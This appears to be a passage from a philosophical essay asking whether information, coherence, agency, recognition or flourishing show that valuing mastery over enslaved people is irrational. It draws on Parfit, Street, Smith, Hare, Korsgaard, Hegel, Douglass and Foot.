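A master who gives his slaves' suffering no weight is harder to classify. If the pin man falls outside the human horizon because he fails to *notice* that people feel pain, this master falls inside it, since he relies on his slaves' fear of pain every day. If the pin man falls outside because he does not *care* about their pain, so do the master and many slave traders. But then the horizon does not mark the limits of what human beings have been able to value, since real people have held values outside it.

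Berlin did hold a stricter view about what human beings *should* accept. Hardy (2000), in *Isaiah Berlin's Key Idea*, explains that on this view human nature limits what is desirable, and any decent culture must meet certain requirements. "Cruelty is out", he writes, and so is the arbitrary use of force. This would exclude slavery, but defending the view requires an argument about what human beings need, and whether we can understand a value does not provide one. Berlin told an interviewer that every culture had recognised at least a minimum of human rights, but that some had denied them to slaves and heretics.

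We can understand what a master wants without thinking better of him. Yao suggests that the relevant kind of intelligibility is the kind we need to respond to people with attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. If we met the pin man, we would try to restrain him and perhaps find him a doctor, but it would be hard to resent him for long. Enslaved people had no difficulty resenting their masters, whose motives they often understood very well.

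## Whether coherence and full information rule out cruel values

We can understand a person's motive and still think he has made a mistake. A planter might want command over other people only because he believes something false about them, or because he has never seriously imagined living under it himself. To find out, we would have to ask what he would want if he were better informed and more coherent, a test philosophers call *idealisation*. If nobody could still want slaves under those conditions, reason would limit what people can value.

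### What idealisation can correct

False beliefs are the easiest thing to correct. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but does not know they are incompatible. If she knew what the marriage would be like, she would presumably stop wanting it.

A person can also know the facts without having imagined them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple cannot learn from a description whether they would like it. To address this, the philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. The Romans who heard their neighbour whipping his servants had the information, but they had not gone through anything like this process.

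Nobody could have all the experiences that full information would require. Sobel doubts that anyone could know what each of their possible first kisses would be like, because after one kiss a person can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Similarly, a master who spends a month in chains knowing that he will go home afterwards does not learn what it is like to be born a slave.

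Desires can also fail to fit together. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) counts a desire as open to criticism if it is not suitably general or does not belong to a coherent and unified set. Suppose a father wants all his children to do well except the third, and can point to nothing about her that explains the exception. His desires would be more unified if he cared about her too, but they would be just as unified if he stopped caring about the others. Coherence gives him no more reason to make one change than the other. Similarly, it gives a man who is kind to white people and cruel to Black people no more reason to extend his kindness than his cruelty.

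### The Tuesday man and Caligula

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man with no false beliefs whose desires still seem irrational. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

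Allan Gibbard's *ideally coherent Caligula* wants above all to make other people suffer, and his other desires fit around that aim. He has no false beliefs about his victims and can imagine their pain exactly, which is part of what he enjoys. The real emperor was probably less consistent, but Gibbard asks whether consistency and knowledge would have improved him.

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks both men are possible, and that each has the reasons his own values give him. Guardo quotes her definition of constructivism about reasons in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. On this view, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if their judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons.

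Suppose a planter judges that a slave's slow work is a reason to whip him. If the planter cares only about the harvest, and whipping makes people work worse, his judgement fails by his own standards. But suppose Caligula judges that a man's capacity for pain is a reason to torture him, and nothing else Caligula accepts counts against this. According to Street, Caligula then has conclusive reason to torture people.

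Street denies that Caligula has overlooked a reason to stop torturing people, but she isn't recommending torture. Our own values give us excellent reasons to stop him. She thinks a person's reasons depend on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", a phrase the philosopher Kenneth Walden quotes. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard disagree, because they think everyone who values anything is committed to some moral judgements.

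Street makes one exception for constructivism itself, which she thinks follows from every possible starting point. Guardo replies that this conflicts with her view that reasons for *belief* depend on starting points too. He imagines Shannon, who usually accepts what her other beliefs make likely, but thinks she should not when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. Shannon is peculiar, but she still has beliefs, and she need not accept Street's argument.

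If Guardo is right, correcting a master's false beliefs is less neutral than it sounds. Some planters seem to have reasoned about their slaves' happiness in roughly the way Shannon does. They probably accepted ordinary standards of evidence elsewhere, such as when buying land, so we could accuse them of inconsistency. That charge would not apply to a master who consistently reasoned like Shannon.

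### Is the Tuesday man really irrational?

Street argues that the Tuesday man seems less irrational once we fill in the details. Suppose his preferences change at midnight. His earlier selves will arrange for him to suffer on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self will try to cancel the arrangement. These selves are more like two people in conflict than one person who is confused. Suppose instead that he remains indifferent during Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might feel detached from the heat of burning coals. Indy is then quite sensible to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

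Richard Yetter Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy no longer has the preference Parfit described. In a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. He cares about how pain affects him, not about the day. To separate the two, Chappell has Indy choose between suffering intensely on Tuesday, after being brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself, and suffering moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did.

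Chappell is right that Indy differs from the man who chooses Tuesday. But his verdict on that man is, as he says, an intuition, and Street can agree that the man is bizarre and still ask what he has got wrong. Caligula is harder to make sympathetic in the way Indy is, because nobody suggests that Caligula's victims are detached from their pain, so Street has to defend Caligula's coherence without making his aim look any better.

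### Bees and lottery tickets

Charles Darwin imagined a whole society with alien values in *The Descent of Man*, in a passage that appears in Arnhart's *Do the Bee Police Enforce God's Law?* If human beings grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, Darwin wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

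Unlike isolated eccentrics such as Caligula, these people live together, and something like a conscience makes them feel they should kill. If they examined their values together, they might well agree, and further reflection might only make them surer that the killings were right. So agreement within a society, even after careful thought, does not show that another kind of creature would have to agree.

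Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution greatly influenced what we value. Realists have to explain how this influence is related to the independent moral truths they believe in. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be correct. If realists say our ancestors survived because they could perceive moral truths, they are offering a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a simpler one. Parents who felt they had to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not there was any moral truth to perceive.

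This argument does less to explain disagreements about slavery. Gregory of Nyssa and Judge Harris were both human and had presumably inherited much the same emotions. Evolution could have given humans both sympathy and a taste for dominance. If so, our shared nature does not determine which of the two a particular person will keep after reflection.

In a passage that Chappell quotes in *moral lottery* (2011), Street also points out that we might have been any of countless coherent people, including Caligula, Foot's hand-clasper, and a man who counts blades of grass. If there is an independent truth about value, each of them could claim to see it. Without some further reason to trust ourselves, she thinks, we are like people who insist that they have won the New York Lottery before they have any evidence.

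Chappell disputes the odds. We know that every ticket in a real lottery has the same chance, but we have no comparable reason to think that Caligula is as likely as we are to be right about torture. Someone who is confident that torture is bad will think Caligula's chances are very poor. Street would reply, correctly, that this assumes the judgement she is questioning. But anyone who assesses the odds has to rely on some value judgements, and it is not obvious why they should set aside the ones they are surest of.

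### Parfit's argument from agony

Parfit (2001) distinguished *desire-based* theories, on which all our practical reasons come from our desires or aims, from *value-based* theories, on which they come from facts about what we might want or do. He later argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that desire-based theories, which he also called subjective, fail even in the case of our own pain. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines this argument, which runs as follows:

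1. We all have a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. Someone could have no desire now to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation, and desire-based theories imply that this person has no such reason.
3. So desire-based theories are false.

Parfit accepts that a sensation is agony only if the person hates it, and that the person will want it to stop when it comes. But the person may not care about it beforehand, and Parfit takes desire-based theories to count only present desires.

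Sobel accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He thinks a subjectivist can adopt a *Reasons Transfer Principle*, under which anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring that about. The Tuesday man will want relief from agony next Tuesday, so he already has a reason to avoid the operation. Parfit would say that this adds a standard for what people should care about. Sobel replies that the principle only requires people to take account of what they will want later, not to want anything in particular. He compares it to the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, which people normally think a subjectivist can accept. If Parfit still refuses to call the result subjectivism, Sobel would give up the name and keep the view.

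The principle has awkward results when someone's values are going to get worse. Suppose a kind young man knows that he will inherit a plantation and come to love commanding slaves. He would seem to have a reason now to make sure he will have them. Sobel mentions a similar case, of someone who will become vicious and want to torture people, and sets it aside as difficult.

Sobel's principle does not protect the enslaved, because it links a master only to his own later desires, not to the desires of the people he enslaves. Parfit's argument does not protect them either, since it concerns only our reason to avoid *our own* agony. He chose this reason because hardly anyone would deny it. If the argument works, at least one kind of fact gives us reasons regardless of what we now want. That would make it easier to believe that other people's agony gives us reasons too, but we would still need an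 argument for that.

Smith tried to criticise the Tuesday man without appealing to value-based reasons. He said that the man draws an arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, which makes his desires less coherent and unified. Parfit replied that a distinction is arbitrary only if it gives us no reason to care differently. It is not arbitrary to prefer the less painful of two operations, because pain matters, whereas the day of the week does not. Anyone who says this has already judged what is worth caring about.

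We run into the same problem if we call racism arbitrary. To say that John Townsend drew the line between castes in an arbitrary place, we have to claim that a person's colour is no reason to care less about their pain. That claim is surely correct, but Townsend could have denied it without contradicting himself.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). If our desires settle what matters, it is unclear why we should consult improved versions of them instead of the ones we have. Enoch compares this to checking the batteries in a watch, which we do because the watch might show the wrong time. If the time depended on what the watch showed, it could not be wrong, and we would have no reason to check. Similarly, correcting our desires makes sense if they help us discover what is valuable, but not if they *make* things valuable.

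Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they must say that the woman should marry her sweetheart. If they rely on idealised desires, they get more plausible answers, but he thinks they can justify the idealisation only by assuming that there were right answers all along.

Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They need no theory about which flavour she ought to like, because they only want her to respond to the ice cream rather than to a lingering taste of toothpaste. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for the thing as it really is, so a subjectivist has good reason to correct the picture. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the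 Hook*.

Sobel's answer seems to work for ice cream, and it would justify giving a master an accurate picture of slavery, including what it does to the slaves, but not requiring him to care about what he sees. If we say that a "fully informed" master would free his slaves, but count him as fully informed only when their suffering moves him, we have assumed our conclusion. Armstrong came close to this when he said that anyone who knew all the facts would agree that ending slavery benefited the people concerned. A master could agree that it benefited the slaves and still prefer to own them.

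### Smith's convergence argument

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith hoped to show that reason constrains our values more than this. He thought that something is desirable for its own sake if we would want it once our desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Two people could meet the ordinary requirements of information, coherence and unity and still want different things, so he added that desires are immune only if everyone whose desires met those requirements would *converge* on them.

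Smith meant every possible reasoner, not just the people who exist. Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world should contain as much pleasure as possible. For Smith, their agreement would still be arbitrary, because in another possible world everyone might agree on something else. He needed convergence that could not have failed to happen, and it would have to include both Caligula and Darwin's bees.

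Smith expected argument to make people's desires converge. When people change their minds about what is desirable, they tend to change what they want as well, and he thought coherence requires this. Philosophers test their moral beliefs by comparing principles with judgements about cases and revising whichever seem less secure until they all fit, a method called *reflective equilibrium*. Smith thought that as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking, their beliefs would grow closer together and their desires would follow, until, at the limit, ideal reasoners would all want the same things.

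He now says that this argument fails, and explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at their work. Each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them for reasons that seem good to him. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who wants people to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

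If ideal reasoners must converge, at least one of the two is not ideal, and we need a way to tell which. Reflective equilibrium cannot turn bad premises into good conclusions, so we might say that the one who went wrong started from premises that did not deserve his confidence. We would then have to explain which premises do deserve it. Smith cannot answer that they are the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he was trying to use convergence to establish that there is such a truth. In 1994 he tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance from counting as ideal, but he now admits that he never explained how to identify either fault without assuming which desires were correct.

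Shinger and Shcanlon would both condemn slavery, and it is encouraging that two such different theories agree. But their agreement is not enough to show that every possible reasoner would condemn slavery, because we chose two humane philosophers. The pleasure-lovers' agreement likewise doesn't prove that only pleasure matters. If we cannot say without circularity what mistake Shinger or Shcanlon made, we will have the same difficulty with a careful Caligula who has considered their premises and rejected them.

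Smith's failure removes one argument that ideal reasoners would have to agree, but it does not prove that they would disagree. He has since offered another argument that they would have to agree, which starts from what it is to be an agent.

### Which masters would change?

Information is enough to change the mistaken master, but the partial master's response depends on why he gives the enslaved a weight of only 0.2. If he thinks they feel less pain than he does, correcting that belief may be enough. If he has never properly imagined their lives, Brandt's treatment might raise the weight above one third, and he would then prefer abolition even without machines to replace them. But he may simply care more about his own people. This preference can be general, since he can accept that everyone, including his slaves, cares most about their own people. He would then understand why they wanted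 to escape but still stop them.

John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", shows how little information may change a person. He suffered as a slave trader's servant in West Africa before captaining slave ships in the early 1750s. He was already a Christian when he was a captain, and he later wrote that he had felt no scruples about the trade at the time. He left the sea in 1754 but did not publish an attack on the slave trade until 1788. A defender of idealisation can say that he finally paid attention to what he had seen. That may be right, but if years on slave ships did not make him pay attention, it is hard to say in advance how much reflection would be enough, or to be sure that every trader would eventually have changed his mind too.

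With machines available, a small increase in sympathy would lead the dominating master to free his slaves. Without machines, he would prefer abolition only if he gave the slaves' welfare a weight above 0.6, because he would lose the 10 he gains from their work as well as the 8 he assigns to mastery.

Greater understanding could also make him worse. A man who enjoys having power over frightened people may enjoy it more when he can imagine exactly how frightened they are. If that raised the value he put on mastery from 8 to 12, and his sympathy did not change, he would be more attached to slavery after Brandt's treatment than before.

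## Whether a master's own reasoning commits him to respect the enslaved

A cruel master might learn more about his slaves' suffering and remain unmoved. Some philosophers think he still has reason to reject mastery, because he already accepts something that conflicts with it. They have looked for this conflict in his use of moral words, his valuing anything at all, his being an agent, and his wish for respect. Such a conflict might make valuing mastery for its own sake impossible, or just irrational. It might also show only that mastery keeps him from something else he wants.

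Abraham Lincoln tried such an argument in a private note from the 1850s. If A may enslave B because B is darker, then A must be ready to serve the first man he meets with fairer skin. If the reason is intellect, A must serve the first cleverer man he meets. And if A says owning B is in his interest, then anyone who finds it in their interest may enslave A.

### Hare and the fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of moral language that supports arguments like Lincoln's. He knew something about forced labour, because the Japanese army had made him work on the Burma railway as a prisoner of war. Applied to a master, his argument runs as follows:

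1. To judge sincerely that one ought to do something is to prescribe doing it.
2. Moral judgements are universal. Anyone who makes one about a situation must make the same one about every situation with the same general features, whoever is in whose place.
3. So a master who judges that he ought to keep slaves must prescribe that someone keep him as a slave if he is ever in their position, with their characteristics and desires.
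4. He cannot sincerely prescribe this, because he would hate to be a slave.
5. So he must give up his judgement.

*Richard M Hare*, a profile of the philosopher, explains prescribing by contrasting "slavery is wrong," which makes a recommendation, with "slavery barely exists anymore," which states a fact.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagined a man who wants to send his debtor to prison but owes money himself. If the man says that creditors ought to imprison people who do not pay, he is prescribing his own imprisonment. Even if he had no debts, he would still have to say what should happen to him if he had some. Similarly, a master gains nothing by pointing out that nobody is about to enslave him. If he says that only Black people should be slaves, Hare would ask what should happen to him if he were Black.

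A master can avoid the argument by making no moral judgements and buying slaves simply because he wants them. Hare admitted that such a person, whom he called an amoralist, does not contradict himself. Calhoun could not avoid the argument this way, because he had told the Senate that slavery was good. The Greeks Bernard Williams describes could, since they seldom asked whether slavery was just.

Other people do make moral judgements and accept the consequences for themselves. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book, Hare (1963) considers people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal, mainly using the example of a fanatical fascist. Hare suggests telling a Nazi that his real parents were Jewish, and showing him convincing evidence. Most Nazis would not reply that the state should now send them and their families to a camp. But one who did would be consistent,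 and Hare called him a *fanatic*. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) traces this gap in the argument to Hare's strict separation of interests from ideals. On this view, someone pursuing an ideal ought to do whatever accords with it, so no rule of logic can stop them from becoming a fanatic.

Judge Harris preferred the death of every white Mississippian to racial equality. He sounded like a fanatic, but he was offering to die as a white man. Hare's test would have required him to accept that his neighbours should enslave him if he turned out to have an enslaved grandmother, and he never said that they should.

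In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to answer the fanatic by arguing that we do not fully know what another person's situation is like until we want, as strongly as they do, the same things to happen to us if we were in it. The dominating master gains 10 from slavery and values mastery at 8, while the enslaved lose 30. Once he fully understands their position, he also has a preference of strength 30 against being treated as they are. This outweighs his 18 in favor of slavery, so he must free them. For the balance to favor slavery, he would have to value mastery at more than 20. Hare accepted that someone might, and that his theory would then support the fanatic's position, but he did not expect to meet such a person.

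On Hare's theory, moral disputes are disputes about facts. A review of *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books gives the example of a libertarian and a socialist who disagree about property. If Hare is right, both are committed to finding out which social system best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects.

The weak point in Hare's argument is his claim about understanding. A man may know that he would crave heroin desperately if he became addicted, and still not want anyone to give it to him in that case. Likewise, a master might know how badly he would want to escape if he were a slave, and still prescribe that someone should catch him. We can call him callous, but he understands the slave's position well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* is admiring, but says posterity is "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory".

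A theory that adds up preferences also seems to justify slavery whenever slavery yields the higher total. Hare discussed this in "What Is Wrong with Slavery" (1979), using two imaginary Caribbean islands that become independent after the Napoleonic wars. On Juba, a capable sergeant-major from a slave militia takes power and keeps slavery, but forbids cruel punishments and guarantees the slaves a wage. The state can still tell them where to live and work. On Camaica, the slaves free themselves and divide up the land, but chaos and hunger follow. So many Camaicans try to reach Juba and become slaves there that Juba needs a coastguard to keep them out.

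Hare did not deny that a utilitarian would have to prefer Juba, but he answered that such a place is not at all likely to exist. Real masters have nearly unlimited power over other people and, given human nature, they abuse it and become worse people. He concluded that slavery is wrong because it causes misery in practice, and that we should bring people up to reject it without calculating its effects.

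Juba is a strange test of mastery, because Hare removed most of what a dominating master wants. Its slaves have legal rights, which protect them even from private owners. If we put the domination back, Hare has to count the master's enjoyment of it in favour of slavery and rely on the slaves' suffering to outweigh it, which it nearly always would. But this gives a master a reason to free his slaves only if he cares about being able to call his conduct right. Hare's argument shows that most people who *defended* slavery were inconsistent, since few would have accepted it for themselves. It does not show that an amoralist or a true fanatic is irrational, or that mastery is impossible to value.

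### Korsgaard and the mafioso

Christine Korsgaard, the American Kantian, wanted an argument that would reach the amoralist too. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she started from the fact that people value things at all:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. While they are reflecting, they need an answer before they can go on.
2. They find the answer in a *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves, such as being someone's friend or a teacher of music.
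3. A person can give up any one of these identities but needs to have some, because they are human. By "humanity" Korsgaard means the capacity to reflect and act for reasons.
4. So a person who values anything must value their own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so the humanity of others gives a person reasons in the same way as their own.
6. So a person who values anything must value humanity in everyone.

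A planter might get up early to inspect his fields because he thinks a good planter should, and he might care about being a good planter because his father and grandfather were. If he keeps asking why any of this matters, Korsgaard thinks he will find that, like every human being, he needs something to live for. If he regards that need as worthless, he has no reason to get up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) calls this a transcendental argument, which here means an argument about what must be true for valuing to be possible.

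Critics reply that what makes a thing valuable need not be valuable itself. Medicine has value only because people fall ill, but that doesn't make illness good. Similarly, the planter's capacity for reflection might make his harvest matter to him without being valuable for its own sake. Korsgaard answers that humanity is more than a background condition. When we choose an end for a reason, she thinks, we treat our choice as able to make the end worth pursuing, and so attribute a fundamental kind of value to ourselves.

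Even if she is right about this, her argument gives the planter no reason to respect the slaves until it moves from his humanity to theirs. She acknowledged that this takes a further step, and tried to supply it with an example in which you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. She argues that you cannot hear the question as mere noise. You realise that you would resent the treatment and think your tormentor had a reason to stop. You would think so because you are human, and since the stranger is human too, you have the same reason to stop.

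A master could understand his slaves' objections and still not stop enslaving them. When two farmers bid for the same horse, each understands why the other wants it, but neither takes that as a reason to lower his own bid. A master can likewise see his slaves' reasons to escape as facts about what they will try to do. Korsgaard compared purely private reasons to a language only one person could understand, but the farmers' reasons are not private in that sense, because everyone at the auction understands them.

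The philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, attacked the idea that practical identities create obligations. He described an idealised mafioso who sees no point in keeping promises or relieving suffering for their own sake, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous, the mafioso is tempted to run away, but he steels himself because he could not live with himself otherwise. Cohen argued that this man experiences obligation just as a decent person does when he makes himself keep a difficult promise. A young planter who forces himself to whip a man he likes, because a master must not look weak, could describe the same experience.

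Korsgaard granted in reply that the mafioso's obligation was in one sense real, but she thought he had stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why strength and honour mattered, he would find that they depended on the value of his own humanity. That would commit him to the value of everyone's humanity, and so to leaving the Mafia.

The reply depends on the two steps that her critics dispute, so it cannot support them. The mafioso might trace his code back to his need to be somebody, find nothing there about his victims, and stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard also holds that someone who persistently fails to live by universal principles loses their agency. This loss is hard to see in planters who managed large estates, sat in Congress and made plans for their grandchildren. She could say that they were still agents but defective ones, as a house with a leaking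 roof is still a house.

If every step of her argument worked, someone could still be a master, but he would be irrational, because he would deny other people a value that he had to accept in order to value anything. Without the step from valuing himself to valuing others, he is committed only to valuing himself, which most masters already did.

### Smith's ideal agent

The comparison with a bad house suggests another strategy, which is to ask what makes an agent good as an agent. Michael Smith adopted it after abandoning his argument that ideal reasoners would converge. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard, and *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (Davis 2016) gives toasters, burglars and tennis players as Smith's examples. Anyone who understands what a burglar is knows roughly what makes one burglar better than another, even if they disapprove of burglary.

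Smith thinks "agent" is a kind like this. An agent is anything whose behaviour is complex enough that we have to explain it by desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. This includes sharks and magpies, and perhaps some insects. Ideal agents are at the top of the ranking. They do what they have most reason to do in every situation they might face, without depending on luck. Smith tries to find out what such agents would want by comparing two accounts of them and asking on which account their success is more secure.

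On the account inspired by Hume, an ideal agent starts with whatever fundamental desires he has and makes them coherent. He knows how to satisfy them and has the self-control to do so. Smith thinks this agent's success is fragile, because what he does today may ruin something he will want next year. Other agents may also get in his way, unless their desires happen to fit with his, they cannot reach him, or he is powerful enough to dominate them. A slaveholder relies on domination, so he succeeds only as long as he stays stronger than his slaves, which the masters in Saint-Domingue failed to do.

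On Smith's preferred account, ideal agents have two further desires. They want every agent to be able to learn about the world and satisfy desires, which Smith calls wanting to *help*. They also want not to *interfere* with anyone who is using those abilities, unless that person's aim requires interfering with someone else. Smith adds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. If one of them stopped wanting to leave the others alone, he would be open to criticism and would use his self-control to leave them alone anyway. This makes everyone's success more secure, and Smith assumes no facts beyond the natural ones that Hume's followers accept.

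It follows that all agents have a reason to help and not to interfere, whatever else they want. This would include Caligula. Owning a person means being able to interfere with nearly everything they try to do, so it would conflict with the standard for being an agent. Smith places no such requirement on our other desires. He used to worry that they were arbitrary, but now thinks their arbitrariness allows people to choose how to live.

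Davis sets out the steps of Smith's earlier argument that an agent who needs others to leave him alone should also want to leave them alone. We can apply these steps to a planter who wants to believe that his slaves are content. If he is good at getting what he wants, he will go on believing it even as they run away, and so he will be bad at knowing the world. His mind would be more coherent if he also wanted not to interfere with his own judgement, now or later. He also depends on other people not to deceive or disable him. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for him to want non-interference from himself and others but not to want to leave others alone, since they depend on him in the same way.

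The planter can answer that the distinction is not arbitrary to him, because only one of these lives is his. To call it arbitrary by Parfit's test, we would first have to show that a life's being his own gives him no reason to care about it differently. His wish to be secure also gives him a reason to make *other* people respect his plans. He gains nothing directly from respecting theirs, since his good intentions do not constrain anyone else. In Smith's ideal world he is safe because everyone else is ideal too, but actual planters lived among people who were not ideal.

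Smith's standard of security might also favour an ugly alternative. In a world where everyone wants above all to keep to their rank, slaves would want to obey and masters would want to command. Anyone who felt the desire fading would use self-control to stay in their place. The agents in this world might be just as secure as the agents in Smith's. He could reply that his world protects people whatever else they want, while in the other world most people can want only one kind of life. That is a good reason to prefer his world, but it seems to be a moral reason, and he hoped to do without moral reasons. Smith says he has not yet shown his account to be the best one.

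He is also vague about how much weight helping should have against not interfering, and expects people to settle much of this by agreeing on social rules. This matters because Fitzhugh defended slavery as a way of looking after labourers. Davis argues that if Smith's approach works, not interfering is always required and helping only sometimes. On that ranking, Fitzhugh could not excuse owning people by pointing to how well their owners fed them.

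David Enoch, who asked why anyone should idealise their desires, raised a similar question about every theory that derives norms from the nature of agency. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he imagined a sceptic who is told that his behaviour does not count as action unless he has certain aims. The sceptic is happy to be a *shmagent*, someone very like an agent but without those aims. Similarly, a person who moves chess pieces with no interest in winning can agree that he is not playing chess and carry on moving them.

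The philosopher Luca Ferrero replied in 2009 that we can quit chess and do something else, but we cannot quit agency in this way, because doing anything else is still acting. Asking why one should be an agent is also acting, and so is deliberately giving up agency. Enoch objected that our inability to avoid something does not show that we ought to care about doing it well.

A slaveholder can ask why he should care about being an ideal agent without claiming to be a shmagent, since Smith already counts him as an agent who falls short of the ideal. Sharks fall even further short without being harmed by it, and a bad burglar has a reason to improve only if he wants to burgle. Smith would answer that a person has reason to do what an ideal version of him would want him to do, so it makes no sense to ask for a further reason to care. The master can accept Smith's use of the word "reason" and still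 not care about such reasons.

So whether Smith has shown mastery to be irrational depends on whether we accept his standard for agents as the standard of reason. His point that domination is fragile supports a simpler claim, that mastery has drawbacks for the master. Hale, who feared a slave revolt, would have agreed, but he still wanted to keep slavery.

### Hegel's master and the honour of other men

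The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought the master would fail at something more personal. In a passage of his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people meet, and each wants the other to recognise him as a free and independent being. Each fights to prove that he values his freedom more than his life. Killing the other would not bring recognition, since a dead man cannot give it. So the fight ends when one decides that he would rather live, and becomes the other's slave.

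The master now has someone to acknowledge him, but he regards this person as little more than a tool. Recognition satisfies us only when it comes from someone whose judgement we respect, and he does not respect his slave's. Meanwhile the slave, who has to work, sees his own skill in the things he makes and begins to understand himself as more than a tool. On this account, a master who wants recognition has chosen a way of life that prevents him from getting it.

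Orlando Patterson replied to Hegel in *Slavery and Social Death* that a master did not need his slaves' recognition, because he could get it from other free people, including other masters. Potlatch leaders and Tupinamba warriors were showing off to their own people, and even Townsend's poor white men, who owned nobody, had a rank that other white men acknowledged. Patterson also rejected Hegel's hopeful account of work, since nothing in the nature of slavery requires a slave to be a worker. But he agreed that slaves had a special reason to value freedom, because they knew what it was to lack it.

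An episode in Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* (1845) fits both views. When Douglass was about sixteen, his owner hired him out to Edward Covey, a Maryland farmer known for breaking the will of slaves. One day Douglass fought back for nearly two hours, and Covey never whipped him again. As in Hegel's story, Douglass had risked his life to be treated as more than property, and he wrote that the fight revived his sense of manhood. But he also wondered why Covey had not sent him to the public whipping post. His best explanation was that Covey wanted to protect his reputation among other white men as a slave-breaker, which would have been ruined if they had learned that a boy had beaten him.

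Patterson's reply works for masters who wanted honour in general, but not for those who wanted recognition from the slaves themselves, and there is some evidence that many owners did. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), the historian Eugene Genovese described planters' shock during the Civil War when the servants they trusted most left for the Union army's lines. Owners complained of ingratitude, which makes sense only if they had expected affection and thought they had it.

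A master who wants sincere affection from a man he enslaves will find that his own power makes it hard to get. If he can have the man whipped for insolence, the man will claim to be fond of him whether or not it is true, so the master learns very little from hearing it. He could find out by freeing the man and seeing whether he stayed. This disadvantage of mastery may be serious for someone who wants to be loved, but it does not make his values contradictory. He can want both command and sincere affection while knowing that he will probably have to give up one of them. A master who enjoys being feared does not have this problem, because he can tell quite easily whether he is feared.

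## Whether flourishing sets limits on values

Philosophers in an older tradition explain the master's mistake by what human beings need, rather than by a flaw in his reasoning. People need food, rest and safety whatever they want, and these philosophers usually add affection, the use of one's mind and some control over one's own life. On this view, to value something for its own sake is to take a position on how to live well, and that position can be wrong. A man can follow a consistent diet that starves him. Similarly, Caligula's values may fit together as Street describes and still be mistaken, because they wreck lives.

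If this is right, a slaveholder's love of mastery is more than a different starting point from ours. But slavery mostly wrecked the lives of people other than the slaveholder, so anyone making this argument needs to explain what is wrong with his values when his own life seems to be going well.

### Foot on owls and people

Philippa Foot turned to moral philosophy because of the Nazis. In a conversation published as *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve 2009), she recalled that news of the concentration camps reached Oxford as she returned there in 1945. Leading philosophers at the time held that moral judgements express attitudes. Foot thought that, on their view, telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" would only announce that her attitude differed from his.

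Her eventual alternative, which Foot set out in *Natural Goodness* (2001), begins with plants and animals:

1. We can describe how members of a species live: how they grow, feed, defend themselves and reproduce.
2. These descriptions imply standards. Owls hunt at night, so an owl that cannot see in the dark is defective.
3. Human beings also have a way of life, and they need certain traits to live it. They need courage, for example, as a plant needs strong roots.
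4. So a person who lacks these traits has a defect in the same sense as the owl, although the defect is in the person's will.

The descriptions in the first step, such as "Humans have 32 teeth", can be true even if most humans don't have 32. Foot's former student Michael Thompson noticed that we talk this way only about living things. A river can be too dry for a farmer's purposes, but not defective as a river. Lacking a trait counts as a defect only if the trait plays a part in the creature's life. A peacock needs its coloured tail to attract a mate, whereas Foot thought a blue tit without its blue patch would merely be odd.

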